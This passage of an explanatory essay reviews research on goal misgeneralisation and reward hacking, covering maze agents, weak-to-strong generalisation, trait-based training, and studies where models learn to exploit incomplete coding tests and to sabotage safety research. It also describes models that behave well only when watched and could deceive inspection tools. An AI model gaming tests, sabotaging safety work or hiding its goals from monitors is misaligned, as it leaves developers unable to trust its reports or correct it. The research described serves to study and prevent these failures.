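The keys are the closest match to approval, which is useful to the developer only as a sign of good work, just as a key is useful only for opening a chest. When keys were scarce, collecting every key was a good way to earn rewards, so the agent had no reason to learn that keys had no value of their own.

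In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward had been correct throughout training, but it gave the agent no way to tell whether colour or shape mattered.

More varied training often helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. But the variation has to be large enough. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within an area near the corner, the agent kept relying on the cheese's location until the area was quite large.

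Language models can also learn the wrong rule from correct examples. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a DeepMind model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown values. Each example contained questions to the user about the missing values, followed by the answer. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher produced the question "What's 6?" before the answer. It had apparently learned to produce at least one question first.

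Many of these experiments were built to produce goal misgeneralisation, so they show that it can happen but not how often. Goal misgeneralisation is also harder to identify in a model trained on human ratings. InstructGPT once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have contained few harmful requests, so it learned to be informative whatever the question. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred that answer. Without the ratings for similar requests, nobody can tell whether the feedback was wrong or the model generalised badly.

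### Learning more than the rater knows

A model can also generalise in a helpful way and do better than the ratings it learned from. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. The weak model stood in for a person supervising a system more capable than they are. Burns and colleagues measured success by

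(student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − weak supervisor's accuracy).

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and a strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the other two.

The strong models consistently did better than the weaker models that labeled their training data. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the training method also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. The strong model apparently already had much of the ability the task required, and the weak labels were enough to bring it out.

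The result was much weaker for reward models, which matter most here. Strong models trained on a weak model's labels to predict which chatbot answers people prefer usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Burns and colleagues also warn that a very capable model may imitate human mistakes more easily than the strong models in their experiments imitated the weak models' mistakes. In that case the model could learn what its raters will say instead of what they are trying to judge.

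### Good behaviour that spreads

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations improves it in others. They described fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model create difficult conversations in twelve fields to test those traits. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data, while a comparison model used only ordinary data and the same amount of computing.

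The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of honesty, reward hacking, safety, health advice and similar areas. It did significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

A narrower experiment is more informative about situations nobody rated. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on good behaviour in health conversations only, and it did better on 17 of 19 tests, including ones unrelated to health. On a test of whether models cheat at impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

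Rewarding the traits significantly improved results on seven of ten representative tests. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten improved significantly, so the gains depended on the criteria and not just on the conversations. This supports Christiano's hope that better feedback can shape more than the behaviour scored directly.

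Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. Refusals don't explain all of the gains, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only requests that neither model refused.

It is harder to rule out that the model learned to please graders, because a model that learned to satisfy a grader who values honesty could also do well on many tests of honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues consider the related possibility that the model recognises when it is being tested. The model did better on 14 of 16 tests based on real use, which should be harder to recognise as tests, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. This suggests that at least some of the improvement carries over to ordinary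 use, though it doesn't show what goal the model learned.

The good behaviour also seemed hard to undo. After further training on bad medical advice, the model's score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through any reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning might therefore have given some of the same protection.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

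Jagadeesh and colleagues began with earlier findings that bad behaviour spreads in a similar way. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

In a November 2025 study from Anthropic, models first learned about reward hacks from text, then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that allowed such hacks. They learned to exploit the reward, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had set out to train, including trying to sabotage safety research. Hubinger cites this result as evidence that a model can become misaligned without anyone intending it.

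One remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training to do the unwanted thing. Models trained this way are less likely to misbehave when the instruction is absent. One plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating teaches it to ignore its instructions if they forbid cheating, but to follow them if they ask for it. If so, the same reward can teach different things depending on how the model understands the task.

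If a programmer repeatedly and mistakenly rewards a coding agent for fixes that secretly hide errors, the agent might therefore become less honest in work unrelated to error handling. The Anthropic study concerned rewards that a model could hack, so it doesn't show how many occasional rating mistakes it would take to have this effect.

### A model that knows what its tests miss

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied what a model learns before it starts to cheat. They trained open models to write programs and rewarded the models when their programs passed an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three known weaknesses. One was that a program could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to every correct answer. They used a more complete set of tests, kept out of training, to measure how good the programs really were.

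At each stage of training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model the same solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how any trick in it worked. Two other language models scored the answers. In the main experiment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model became able to answer these questions in that order.

| Training step | What appeared |
|---|---|
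| 27 | Judging whether a solution is correct |
| 47 | Predicting whether the tests will accept it |
| 103 | Explaining how to exploit the tests |
| 164 | Sustained cheating, in at least 25% of solutions |

In some cases, the model's knowledge of the tests predicted later cheating better than its current behaviour did. Twenty steps later, versions that had cheated less than 5% of the time but recognised most of the tricks were cheating 37% of the time, while versions that had already cheated 15–30% of the time but recognised few tricks were cheating only 25% of the time.

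At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues started training one copy of the model on correct rewards. Its cheating rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later reached 3%, but its accuracy at recognising the tricks fell only slightly. When they restored the faulty tests after 80 steps, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

The correct rewards stopped the cheating, but the model still knew how to cheat and quickly did so when cheating was rewarded again. A developer who had judged it by its behaviour before then would have thought the problem was solved. Knowing how to cheat isn't harmful in itself, since a good code reviewer also needs to know what tests miss. The model had also learned to cheat before it was given correct rewards, so this part of the experiment can't show what a model would learn if its rewards were correct from the start.

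Versions of the model that recognised more of the tricks also gave more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. Recognition explained 77% of the variation in misalignment between versions. Both rose during training, which could account for much of the link, although recognition began to rise about 45 steps before misalignment did.

### Better ratings, more situations or a look inside

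Better ratings can fix the failures that raters could have caught. They stop rewarding shortcuts, remove the advantage that Cotra expects approval-seeking models to have, and may encourage good behaviour elsewhere, as the OpenAI experiment suggests. But they can't separate two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every rated situation. Ten thousand more correct ratings of ordinary code changes wouldn't help with this, just as ten thousand more levels with the coin at the right-hand end wouldn't separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of moving right.

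To separate such goals, the developer needs situations where they lead to different actions. For the coding agent, a hurried reviewer could decide whether to accept each change, while a careful reviewer with an assistant later sets the reward. An agent that aims to please whoever accepts its changes would then earn less reward than one that aims to write good code. But it might still learn to please the careful reviewer. The decisive test would then be to give the agent a chance to take control of the rating itself, but no developer could safely offer a real chance, and a capable agent might recognise a fake one.

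Developers also have to think of the right kinds of variation. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book Alice's meetings with friends in restaurants. When the pandemic starts and Alice asks for a video call, the assistant persuades her to meet at a restaurant by falsely claiming that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. Every rating before the pandemic would have been correct, and few developers would have thought to include a pandemic in training.

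Developers can deal with unforeseen situations by keeping several models that all fit the ratings and asking a person whenever the models disagree. If one coding model would reject an ambiguous date and another would guess, the programmer decides. Shah and colleagues warn that this method can be too cautious if every model has to agree. It also helps only if the models have learned different goals, and models trained in the same way may all have learned to seek approval.

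The most dangerous case is a model that behaves well in every test because it knows people are watching. Its actions don't reveal the problem, so the developer has to examine its reasoning or internal activity. Shah and colleagues point out that a model can deceive people on purpose only if it knows they would object, and a developer could look for that knowledge. Like Leike, they suggest that an assistant built from the same network could report that knowledge. They also warn that selecting models by what such tools find could produce a model that deceives the tools too.

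Beigi and colleagues showed that this kind of inspection can work in a simple case. They found patterns in the model's internal activity that corresponded to judging correctness, predicting the tests and planning an exploit. These patterns appeared a few steps before the model could show the same abilities in its answers. Suppressing all three lowered the cheating rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected general coding accuracy, though it also made more programs fail the tests in the ordinary way. They found the patterns by comparing solutions on which the model clearly showed knowledge of the tricks with solutions on which it didn't, which was possible because they already knew the tricks. A developer looking for a goal that has never affected the model's behaviour would have no such examples.
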